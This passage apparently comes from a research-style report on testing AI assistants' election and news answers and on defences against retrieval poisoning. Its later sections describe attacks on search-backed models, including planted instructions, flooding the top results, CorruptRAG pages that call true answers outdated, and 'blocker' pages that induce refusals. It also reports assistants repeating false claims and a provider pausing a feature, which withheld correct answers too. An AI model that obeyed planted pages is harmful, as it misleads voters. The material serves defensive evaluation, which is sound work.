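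The audit would have to be much larger than those of 2025. Detecting a difference between false-answer rates of 15% and 5% takes about 140 independent answers per group. With two wordings, three languages and two repeats, an assistant gives 12 answers per claim. If those 12 answers have a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs about 600 answers, or 50 claims, in each group. NewsGuard used 15 claims in March 2025, and Alyukov and colleagues asked 13 questions.

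Finally, the tester should ask about group A again every week, because reliable coverage will appear for some of the claims. The tester can then compare answers about the same claim before and after its first fact-check. The comparison is still imperfect, since fact-checkers pick the claims that are spreading fastest. A fact-checking organisation with more claims than it can cover in a week could solve this by tossing a coin to decide which of two equally urgent claims to cover first. If false answers then become less common for the first claim but not for the second, the fact-check is the likely cause.

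## Watching answers in the weeks before an election

Just before an election, a fact-checker who checks one claim and leaves another for the following week may be too late, because a correction can't help people who have already voted. The same deadline affected tests of search-backed assistants on the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which covered every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and thousands of state and local offices. Journalists and researchers ran these tests from the spring until the final days before the vote.

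### Why these weeks are different

More people ask about an election as the vote approaches, since few ask who is on their ballot before the ballot exists. Estimates of how many ask an AI model vary widely. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five respondents said they had used AI to look up election information, but that survey may also have counted people who only read the AI summaries above their search results.

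Some voters also ask whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an answer in which Claude recommended Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, over a member of the City Council. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also reports chatbots recommending candidates. An answer key can't cover these questions, but a monitor can still record whether the recommendation changes from week to week.

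Most of a ballot is local, and local subjects have few reliable pages. National outlets cover a close Senate race every day, while a candidate for county commissioner may have only an official listing and a campaign page. Voting rules also differ between states and often between counties. A single request for a voter guide can therefore require an assistant to search for several subjects that are data voids.

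Publishers know the election date years ahead, so anyone who wants to influence the answers can have pages ready. Voting also starts before election day. Texas opened early voting on 19 October, and an answer that misled someone that morning could stop them from voting even if the provider fixed it by the afternoon. An election monitor therefore has to measure how long an error lasts as well as how often it occurs.

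### Voter guides for every county

The Washington Post and the data firm Promptwatch tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity. Using an address in each of the roughly 3,100 U.S. counties, they asked for a voter guide that listed every race and what the candidates said about the biggest issues.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that 48% of the guides didn't say which congressional district the address was in. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, so about 41 of every 100 guides gave the right district and 11 gave a wrong one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they seldom named a district. A table that counted only wrong answers would rank these three best, so the dated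 key needs a separate label for withheld answers.

These percentages are shares of counties, not voters. Because each county has one address, Los Angeles County, with roughly ten million people, counts as much as a county with a few hundred. To estimate how many voters get a wrong answer, a tester has to weight each address by the population it represents.

Many of the errors were unrelated to recent changes. ChatGPT said Missouri had a Senate race and Alexa said New York did, though neither state had one that year. Other answers were out of date. AI Mode put an address in the wrong Maryland district and said that district's congressman, Steny Hoyer, was facing a challenger, although he had announced his retirement in January. Anyone who started monitoring in October would have found such errors in the first round and could have mistaken them for an effect of the campaign.

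Schaul and Duncan traced one of ChatGPT's errors to myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. ChatGPT named the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, and cited the site, which had made the same mistake. The site's owner has since corrected the page, so a tester could ask ChatGPT the same question again. If it now gives the right district and still cites the site, the page was probably the cause of the error.

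### Questions about how to vote

Assistants did better on voting rules, though they still made many mistakes. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested six models in June with questions about ten states. For each state, every model was asked 15 ordinary questions, on topics such as identification and postal voting, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. Each question was asked in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers in total.

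In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary questions were flawed. About 6% were outdated, 6% were inaccurate for other reasons, and 16% were incomplete. De la Fuente and colleagues called an answer incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. An election monitor needs this label too, because an answer like "yes, you can vote by post" is true but may still lead someone to lose their vote.

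GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, and the other four models between 61% and 66%. The top two gave 150 answers each, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's model gave outdated answers to 20% of the English questions, some with dates from 2024. Across all six models, the share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71% to 55% in Spanish. When asked leading questions, no model affirmed a misleading claim more than 4% of the time.

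The models mostly cited government websites for ordinary questions, which is very different from what the Post found. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Every state publishes its rules for postal voting, but no official page summarises where all the candidates on the ballot at one address stand on the biggest issues. The questions may not explain all of the difference, because ISD used developer interfaces for five of its six models and the Post tested later.

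ISD asked each question once and picked states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, so its figures don't describe the whole country. They also can't be compared with the Post's autumn results to show what changed after June. Two other tests used different measures from ISD's and the Post's. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The study also reported a 90% failure rate, which counted any problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative information less than half the time.

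### The Ballot Brief and other AI-written sources

The Ballot Brief was among the sites the chatbots cited most. In the Post's September round, it was the top source for both ChatGPT, which cited it in 22% of its answers, and Copilot, which cited it in 75%. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, uses AI agents to search the web and compile profiles of thousands of candidates. He is a former executive at the video platform Rumble and has also held senior roles at Google and Zoom.

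Duncan and Schaul found many mistakes on the site. It credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this in an answer. It merged two California politicians named Robert Garcia into one profile and gave several House members the wrong committee jobs. Other members of Congress had profiles with no voting record and a false note that they seemed to have no campaign website.

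Ezrick told the Post that he strives for accuracy and changed how the site works after seeing the newspaper's findings. He also said he wanted to give voters as much information as possible without being their only resource. The mistakes the Post lists are muddled facts, not arguments for one party, so they are evidence of unreliability. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) treats the site as a case of political influence, but a test for political slant would have to compare how the site describes candidates from each party.

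Chatbots also regularly cited two other new sites, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote. Each is a tiny operation that relies on AI to gather and summarise its data. An assistant that cites one of them is summarising another model's summary, so a mistake by either model can reach the voter. The founder of Smarter.Vote says AI bots have cited it 1.7 million times, far more than its number of human visitors, and thinks they cite it so often because it lists its sources.

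Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral researcher at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16% of the sources that chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots cited inaccurate pages, because AI-written pages can be accurate and people also publish errors. A tester should record who or what wrote a page but judge its reliability by checking its facts.

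Ballotpedia, a much larger site with about 90 staff, is one of the country's main election references, but it was missing from ChatGPT's answers for part of the campaign. Two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign discovered that the site was blocking ChatGPT. Its chief executive blamed faulty security settings, the same problem as in the invented ferry operator example. Ballotpedia lifted the block in October, weeks before the vote.

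### What two rounds can separate

After the Post showed its results to OpenAI, it ran a second round, in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in only 4% of answers. Chance can't plausibly explain the fall. About 54 independent answers per round are enough to detect a change of that size, and addresses across the whole country should provide at least that many, even though counties in the same state share some candidates. Several other explanations fit the published facts:

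| Possible cause | What supports it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI acted against the site | OpenAI says it improves answers when people report problems | Withhold some findings from OpenAI until after the second round |
| Ballotpedia replaced it | Ballotpedia lifted its block in the same week that the Post contacted OpenAI | Check whether Ballotpedia gained the citations that the Ballot Brief lost |
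| The Ballot Brief changed | Ezrick altered the site after seeing the Post's findings | Compare saved copies of its pages |
| ChatGPT wrote fewer full guides | The Post noticed that ChatGPT seemed to handle these requests differently after the contact | Calculate the share only among answers that list candidates |
| A new model or new search queries | Either can change what a search returns | Save the model's name and the queries |

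The first explanation is the most likely, given the timing and OpenAI's statement. But the share would also have fallen if ChatGPT had begun to decline these requests, and voters would then have received less information rather than better information.

Claude moved in the opposite direction. In September it mostly used established voter guides run by non-profits, but in the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief. The site was therefore still available to at least one assistant, and no single change to the web can easily explain both results. Claude's search service might have ranked the site higher, or a new version of the model might have written different queries. Anthropic did not explain the change.

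Weekly rounds would have helped narrow down the cause. If ChatGPT's share had started to fall before the Post contacted OpenAI, the contact could not have caused the decline. A sharp drop the day after would have suggested that OpenAI was responsible, and a gradual decline that matched a rise in Ballotpedia citations would have suggested that the end of the block was. Two rounds were enough for the Post's purpose, which was to show that the chatbots relied on such sites.

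### Partisan sites that look like local news

Unlike the Ballot Brief, which is open about what it is, some publishers disguise political messages as local journalism, which American critics call "pink slime". For *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), published by Politico on 25 September, NewsGuard's analysts collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, using election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the answers.

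Groups on both sides run such sites:

- On the Democratic side, Courier Newsroom was expanding into nine more states before the midterms, for a total of 20 outlets, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Dem ‘Fake News’ Op Expands to 9 More States Ahead of Midterms*. The Free Beacon is a conservative outlet. A Democratic operative founded Courier, and its backers include George Soros and Reid Hoffman.
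- On the Republican side, One Nation, which supports the party's Senate candidates, runs at least six sites in states with important Senate races. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified them through their Facebook advertisements, on which One Nation spent between $198,900 and $274,640.
- The California Courier, which is a separate publication, does not disclose its owners. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) found apparent ties to a network of conservative organisations. According to a researcher it quotes, that network expanded right-leaning news sites in three other states just before the 2024 election.

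Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that, in NewsGuard's results, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. These figures add up to the overall 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a search service with no political preference could have produced the same gap. Testing for a preference would require counting the pages on each side that matched each question.

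The 48.2% is also probably higher than the share of all election answers that cite such sites, because NewsGuard's analysts asked about candidates and issues that the sites had covered. Each chatbot answered only 24 prompts, so its rate is a rough estimate. ChatGPT's 70.8% could be anything from about 51% to 85%, and Grok's 29.2% from about 15% to 49%. The five chatbots in between are too close to rank.

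The missing disclosures are a firmer result. Only one of the 168 answers identified a site it cited as partisan, and in 7.7% a partisan site was the only source named in the text. The Alaska Independent, run by a progressive publisher, and the Alaska Navigator, run by One Nation, both covered that state's Senate race, but a reader couldn't tell from their names who ran them. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots, so it has an interest in this result too, but anyone with the saved answers could check the finding.

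A partisan article may be entirely accurate, so a monitor shouldn't count a citation of one as a false claim. It should separately measure the share of answers that rely on a partisan source without saying so.

### A fake video during early voting

On 20 October, the second day of early voting in Texas, an X account posted a fake video, probably made with AI, in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico of abusing him. Talarico, a former teacher, was the Democratic candidate for the Senate. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar false story in 2024 about Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

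The video created its own data void, as the story of the invented Danish pilot had done.

| When | What happened | What a search could find |
|---|---|---|
| September | Someone opened an X account under a real man's name and photograph | Nothing, because the claim didn't exist yet |
| Tuesday 20 October | The account posted the video, which drew more than 850,000 views in its first day | Posts that spread the claim |
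| Wednesday morning, 21 October | Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated the claim | Mostly the same posts, and perhaps the first rebuttals |
| During Wednesday | A fact-check appeared, and Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516 | Reliable pages that rejected the claim |

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, is the source for the September and Wednesday details about the account and Graphika. It also reports that fifteen automated accounts shared the video at once, before a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it. The fact-check was Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). The man whose identity the account had taken told Lead Stories that he was not the person in the video.

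The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how NewsGuard questioned the chatbots on Wednesday morning. When NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Gemini and Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI Overview, citing pages that did not mention the allegation. A tester who looked only at the cited pages would have recorded no exposure to the claim and missed the failure.

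The wording of this question makes it hard to score. Somebody had accused him, but in a fake video, so a bare "yes" is literally true and badly misleading. The correct answer was at first that the accusation came from an unverified video, and later that the video was fake. The tester has to put both answers in the key before scoring, and give the "unverified" answer an end date once reliable evidence exists.

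NPR's August test had more reassuring results, but it used stories that had already been fact-checked, whereas the story here was less than a day old. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists newly published debunks as one reason that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different results.

A tester who had asked the question again every few hours would have seen two delays. The first, between the video and the first reliable page about it, depends on journalists and fact-checkers. The second, between that page and the first correct answer, depends on the search service and the model. An assistant that repeats a rumour when nothing else has been published about it has a different fault from one that still repeats it twelve hours after a fact-check appeared. Both delays matter to voters whether or not Storm-1516 was aiming at AI models, which the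 Council's article says is unclear. The Pravda network's intentions are disputed in the same way.

### What the companies promised

The tests give a mixed picture of the safeguards that companies announced:

| Company | Announced safeguard | Results from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partnership with Democracy Works, which supplies voting information, and links to verified information under many election answers | ChatGPT invented a Senate race and repeated a site's error about a district |
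| Anthropic | The same kind of partnership and links | Claude named the wrong district for more than one address in five |
| Google | Automatic checks of claims against trusted data | AI Mode listed a retiring congressman as a candidate, and Gemini repeated the Talarico story |
| Microsoft | Midterm safeguards announced in September | Copilot cited the Ballot Brief in 75% of answers and repeated the Talarico story |
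| Amazon | Alexa draws on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia | Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five |

The safeguards may still have helped, but nobody knows how the same assistants would have done without them. To find out, a tester would have to ask the same questions before and after each company switched its safeguard on. The partnerships also cover only part of what people ask. An assistant can use official voting information to correct a registration deadline, but not to find out which of two candidates supports a bill.

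Most chatbots warned that their guides could be wrong or sent voters to a state website, often below hundreds of words that looked authoritative. Jevin West, who co-founded the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, told the Post that such disclaimers have limited effect, though he considered the separate links a step in the right direction.

Amazon paused Alexa's ability to write voter guides after the Post contacted it. The pause stops the false guides, but also the correct ones. In 2024, according to *Voter's Helper*, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's search service also declined election questions and referred people elsewhere, while Perplexity ran an election hub. The hub made mistakes about candidates, and Perplexity later fixed many of the errors.

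### What testers learned in 2024

The assistants that did answer in 2024 were often wrong. Early that year, the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson tested five models on election questions, and half of the answers were inaccurate, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. Nevada has allowed people to register on election day since 2019, but four of the five models said that registration would close weeks earlier, according to Fortune (2024). ISD's 2026 rate of outdated or inaccurate English answers was much lower, at 12%, but ISD used different questions, models and scoring, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

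Tracking how answers change during a campaign requires repeated tests. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a structured survey of more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024, systematically varying the questions' content and format. Near-daily answers let a researcher tell whether a change came just before or just after a model update, which the Post could not do with one round in September and another in October.

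### A calendar for the monitor

Few testers can run thousands of questions a day, and for most of a campaign they don't need to. The schedule below concentrates testing where answers are likely to change quickly or where errors can do the most harm. Its dates would have suited the 2026 midterms in Texas.

| Stage | Dates | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | June to August | Ask every question at least twice per round, in several rounds, and measure ordinary variation |
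| Candidate list | Early September | Add the final candidates to the key, with withdrawals and the districts for each test address |
| Weekly rounds | Mid-September to 18 October | Ask the full set and review the most-cited sites |
| Daily rounds | 19 October to 3 November | Ask a smaller set about voting rules, candidates and the closest races |
| Rapid checks | Within hours of a new claim | Ask about the claim every few hours for two days, then daily |
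| After the vote | 4 November until officials certify the results | Ask who won, and repeat part of the full set |

The tester should finish the baseline before companies announce their election safeguards, which Google and Microsoft did in September. The baseline should include questions about procedures, candidates and local offices, in English and Spanish. The tester should report the groups separately, because ISD's and the Post's results differ so much that an average of the two kinds of question would not describe either kind accurately.

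The tester should draw addresses at random in proportion to population, and add extra ones near district boundaries, where the assistant is most likely to pick the wrong district. Each address needs its own entry in the answer key. The official candidate list matters because someone who lost the primary or withdrew may still have hundreds of pages online, while the current candidate has only a few.

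Each week, the tester should look up who owns any site that has newly entered the top ten sources and check a sample of its facts. It also helps to keep a list of reliable sites that ought to appear. If only one assistant stops citing a site on the list, the tester can ask the site's owner to check whether something is blocking that assistant. Someone with such a list might have noticed well before October that ChatGPT wasn't citing Ballotpedia.

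Daily rounds of testing make sense from the first day of early voting because every extra day that an assistant gives a wrong deadline or polling place affects voters. A smaller set of questions is enough, but the tester also has to check the official pages every day, since a court ruling can change a rule overnight.

For rapid checks, the tester needs neutral wording prepared in advance, such as "What is known about the claim that…?", and a person on call to judge the answers. Each check should record the time, the retrieved pages and the first reliable page on the subject. Before publishing the results, the tester should decide whether the publicity would spread the claim further. A false claim should stay in a question only if the tester has checked that it has already circulated widely.

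Reporting errors to the provider helps voters but can interfere with measuring the assistant. The tester has to report a dangerous error, such as a wrong election date, immediately. The tester can still learn how the provider fixes errors by randomly dividing similar addresses into two groups and reporting errors from only one. If answers improve for both groups, the provider has probably fixed the general problem. If they improve only for the reported addresses, it may have corrected individual answers.

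For days after the vote, the correct answer for some races will be "nobody knows yet." An assistant can therefore fail this round of testing in new ways, by naming a winner too early or by still describing the race as open after officials have certified the result. Northeastern University notes that in the summer of 2024, Alexa couldn't correctly say who had won the 2020 presidential election. Repeating the voter-guide questions for the next local election will also show whether a company has kept its changes or reversed them after the midterms, as Amazon might with Alexa's guides.

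## Limiting the effect of unreliable pages and checking a repair

Pausing a feature, as Amazon did with Alexa's voter guides, is the bluntest way to keep false answers from users. A provider can also act earlier, by controlling which pages the search returns or how the model combines them, or it can have the assistant warn users instead of refusing. Each measure has drawbacks, often for new publishers, because a rule that excludes unknown publishers who lie also excludes accurate ones.

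### Approved and blocked sites

A search can be limited to an approved list of sites that somebody has checked. NewsGuard's journalists have rated more than 36,000 news sources, and the company's chatbot answers only from the roughly 12,000 they consider reliable. NewsGuard promises that no hoaxes from Russian or Chinese disinformation networks will get into the chatbot's answers. That promise is too strong, because reputable outlets sometimes repeat false stories, but the list should exclude the Pravda network and most fake local newspapers.

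The main drawback is that the chatbot ignores two-thirds of the sources that NewsGuard has rated and every site that nobody has rated. The Brennick ferry operator's page isn't a news source, so a list like this would exclude the best evidence on whether dogs can travel.

The reliability of Alexa+ depends heavily on the question. In NewsGuard's audit of three voice assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini readily produced audio of false claims, while Alexa+ declined, which the company attributes to Alexa's access to accurate news. The three products differ in many other ways, so the audit can't isolate that cause. Alexa+ often got congressional districts wrong, perhaps because news reports rarely give the district for a particular house.

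A blocked list excludes known bad sites and leaves the rest of the web available. It reduces coverage less, but a blocked publisher can move to another site. Some chatbots stopped citing Pravda sites in 2025 but kept repeating the same stories from other outlets. Google's spam policy avoids part of this problem by penalising tactics instead of named sites.

### Reliability ratings

A rating allows finer distinctions than a list. A search service can rank low-rated sites lower, or the user can see the score next to the citation. NewsGuard (2026) announced on 12 May that its browser extension would show scores inside ChatGPT and Gemini. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings. The extension displays TASS's score of 15 out of 100 with the advice to "proceed with maximum caution".

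The feature is an extension that users pay $4.95 a month for, not something OpenAI or Google built into their products. It doesn't change what the model reads or writes, and it can't score a site NewsGuard hasn't rated. NewsGuard says its ratings cover sources with more than 95% of online engagement, but a question about a county commissioner may well lead to a page with few readers. The announcement contains no evidence that people who see the scores end up with fewer false beliefs. A tester could test this by giving the extension to a random half of a group of volunteers and then asking all of them about the same answers.

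The best-known objection to NewsGuard is that its ratings are politically biased. NewsGuard gives the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, 20 out of 100. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) reports Newsmax's view that NewsGuard exists to deprive conservative media of advertising. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has published studies arguing that liberal outlets get higher scores. NewsGuard replies that it applies clear criteria, such as whether an outlet regularly corrects its errors, and that Fox News has at times scored higher than the former MSNBC.

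Neither side's evidence settles whether the ratings are biased. A gap in average scores could come from bias or from a real difference in accuracy, and comparing one pair of television channels proves little. A better test would draw articles at random from outlets on both sides and have fact-checkers judge them without knowing the source. If the ratings are fair, equally accurate outlets should get similar scores.

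Relying on one company's ratings would be risky even if they were fair. Every rater makes mistakes, and if all assistants used the same ratings, one mistake could remove a publisher from all of them. NewsGuard also sells to AI companies and audits their chatbots.

A single supplier is also vulnerable to pressure. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025. The FTC says it was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally conspired to withhold advertising from news outlets. NewsGuard calls this retaliation for its journalism and sued in February 2026.

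The FTC dropped the demand in April, after settling with three large advertising groups, which can no longer direct advertisers' money according to views on the accuracy of news unless the advertiser asks. A judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures, and NewsGuard appealed. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, the appeal judges have questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm it suffered. These restrictions cover only advertising, not AI, but they show that a rating company can lose a market for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. An AI provider could reduce the risk by using several raters with different owners and letting publishers appeal their ratings.

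### New sites and related sites

A provider could ignore a site, or rank it lower, for its first few months. The evidence for such a delay is indirect. Novaknown reports that the Alaska Independent, one of the partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, registered its website on 30 May 2026. Ignoring the site for 90 days would have kept it out of answers only until late August, while ignoring it for 180 days would have kept it out until after the November election. But the 180-day delay would also have kept out a genuine local newspaper that opened in Alaska on the same day.

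Delaying new sites also doesn't stop false content posted on established platforms. The most effective false article about the invented paperweight company appeared on Medium, and the fake video about James Talarico appeared on X. Search services may already be slow to return many new sites, since the test pages that Guerra and colleagues put on new sites without notifying Google hardly ever appeared. An additional delay would mostly affect publishers who know how to get a site indexed quickly, including professional manipulators and journalists.

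A provider can also limit how many related sites the assistant counts as separate sources. If 20 sites copy one article, the assistant has only one source for the claim. To find related sites, the provider can look for shared owners, near-identical text, matching publication times and shared contact details. NewsGuard once identified 36 unreliable Italian-language sites that had the same postal address.

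Grouping pages only by owner can be unfair to honest publishers. Two newspapers with one owner may each send a reporter to the same council meeting, and their accounts are then partly independent. If both print the same Associated Press report, they count as one source on that subject. The provider therefore has to group pages by claim as well as by owner. It will still miss some groups, because translation and AI rewriting can hide the common origin of two pages.

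### One answer from each page

Some defences assume that a few bad pages will get through. Normally the model reads all the retrieved pages together, so a single page with a false claim or a hidden instruction can change the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a method called RobustRAG that prevents this by keeping the pages apart. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the research term for having a model answer from retrieved text.) In its simplest form, for questions with a fixed set of possible answers, it has three steps:

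1. The search returns $k$ pages, usually ten.
2. The model answers the question once from each page alone, and says "I don't know" if the page doesn't help.
3. The answer with the most votes wins.

Each bad page now has at most one vote, whatever its author writes. Suppose someone gets $k'$ bad pages into the top ten, which pushes the same number of honest pages off the bottom of the list. Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer among the remaining honest pages, and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. The bad pages can't change the result if

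$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

because even if they all vote for the runner-up, it stays behind.

Suppose the Brennick ferry still takes dogs. The ten honest pages, in order, lead to the answers yes, yes, no, yes, yes, yes, don't know, yes, no and yes. The two "no" answers come from old forum threads.

| Bad pages added | Votes from remaining honest pages | Honest lead | Worst possible count | Is "yes" guaranteed? |
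|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 yes, 2 no | 4 | 6 yes, 3 no | Yes |
| 3 | 5 yes, 1 no | 4 | 5 yes, 4 no | Yes |
| 4 | 5 yes, 1 no | 4 | 5 yes, 5 no | No |
| 6 | 3 yes, 1 no | 2 | 3 yes, 7 no | No |

Simple voting doesn't work for open questions, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without rereading the pages.

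Xiang and colleagues tested this on 100 short-answer questions about the news, with ten passages from Google Search for each. Mistral-7B, a small model, answered 69% correctly when it read all the passages together and 71% with the keyword method. They could prove for 38% of the questions that the answer would stay correct whatever one bad passage contained. They could prove the same for 71% of multiple-choice questions, where plain voting works.

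The 38% is a minimum, and the keyword method did much better against an actual attack. In a test with a planted false passage, the undefended model was right 16% of the time and gave the planted answer 80% of the time. With the keyword method, those figures were 72% and 15%.

RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary answer. Its answers also lose detail. With the keyword method, the quality score for short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Xiang and colleagues left for future work questions that need facts from several pages. "Can I take my dog on the last boat?" could be one of these, if the rule on dogs and the timetable are on different pages.

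### When flooding supplies most of the pages

In the last row of the ferry table, the pet-transport firm has published its false claim on many sites and holds six of the ten places. The false answer wins the vote by seven to three. A service that warned users only when the lead was narrow would give no warning here. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the share of guaranteed answers fell to zero when five of the ten passages were bad.

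Grouping related sites can correct the vote. If the provider recognises that all six pages come from one firm and counts them once, the result is three yes and two no. If the firm disguises its sites as those of two separate publishers, the result is a tie. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the provider can identify sites with the same owner.

Later methods improve on RobustRAG but still need most pages to be honest. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets one answer from each page, then uses a second model to mark every pair of answers that contradict each other. It looks for the largest set of pages without a contradiction and, if two sets are equally large, takes the one with the higher-ranked pages. The answering model then reads all the pages in that set together, which preserves detail. With GPT-4o-mini, its biographies scored 80.1, compared with 61.2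 for RobustRAG and 81 with no defence.

Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions people had typed into Google fell from 66.6% to 31.2% when the top page contained a planted instruction. With ReliabilityRAG, it fell only from 66% to 59.6%. The formal guarantee holds when up to a fifth of the pages are unreliable, provided that the second model rarely misses a contradiction. If that model never misses one, the guarantee holds for any share under half. The model ReliabilityRAG used was right 70.2% of the time on a deliberately difficult test, so it is far from catching every contradiction. Favouring higher-ranked pages also favours established sites.

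*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small combinations of pages and chooses one that is close in meaning to more than half of the others. Ten pages make 45 pairs. Two bad pages leave 28 pairs without a bad page, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. On one question set with 20% bad pages, the method reached 71% accuracy and gave the planted answer 1% of the time. The method guarantees a limit on how far bad pages can move a numerical representation of the text's meaning, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. "Dogs may travel" and "dogs may not travel" could have quite similar representations.

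In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) pass each page through a separate model, measure how the page changes that model's internal state, and discard the pages that differ from the majority. They point out that methods that only compare texts fail when attackers write false pages that agree with one another and resemble honest ones. Their proof assumes that fewer than half of the pages are bad and that false pages change the separate model's internal state in a distinct way.

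The researchers assume an honest majority because filling the top results is difficult and expensive. That argument is reasonable for a question about the highest mountain in the world, but much weaker for data voids, where few pages cover the topic and one journalist's article was enough to get a made-up hot dog champion into assistants' answers.

Voting can also make an assistant slower to notice real changes. When the ferry operator bans dogs on 1 June, its page may be the only one of ten that includes the ban, and the other nine will outvote it. Trusting the newest page would fix this case but help a different kind of attacker. Tan and colleagues mention CorruptRAG, an attack in which the planted text describes the correct answer as outdated and supplies a false new one. A better rule for the ferry would give the operator's page extra weight on the operator's own policies. Tests of a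 voting method need questions whose answers have recently changed, because a test with only stable facts would not reveal this delay.

### Warnings and refusals

An assistant can tell the user when the evidence is thin. Google has tried something similar in ordinary search by showing warning banners above the results. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million queries from social media posts that urged people to search for something, and ran them all in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner, nearly always because Google had found no good match. The banner for unreliable results appeared for 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third.

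The average quality of the sites in the results had hardly changed, so Google had probably dropped the banner without solving the problem. Robertson and colleagues used a model trained on Google's banners to estimate that there were 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as banners. The banners were also unstable. When the researchers repeated 301 queries about every four hours in June 2024, an average of 3.2% of the queries with a banner had lost it by the next round. Checking for a warning only once can therefore mislead a tester, just as checking an answer only once can.

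An AI answer can give a more specific warning than a banner. When asked in the August test by NPR and NewsGuard how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Readers can learn from this what is wrong with the evidence, which they can't from a standard line about AI making mistakes. But warnings can also hurt honest publishers. Robertson and colleagues cite research in which warnings about sources of unknown reputation may have slightly lowered trust in accurate sources.

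Declining to answer is the strictest measure. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* describes NewsGuard's first monthly audit in 2024, in which ten chatbots gave 300 responses. Of these, 90 repeated a false claim, 88 gave no real answer and 122 debunked the claim. The refusals didn't make the other responses reliable, since 90 of the remaining 212 (42%) were false. Refusals help only if the provider directs them at the questions the assistant would otherwise get wrong.

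Manipulators can also exploit refusals. Tan and colleagues describe a "blocker" attack, in which a single planted page makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. The pet-transport firm could achieve its aim by stopping the assistant from saying that the ferry allows dogs, without making it say that the ferry bans them. A test should therefore count false answers and unnecessary refusals separately.

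### Checking a repair

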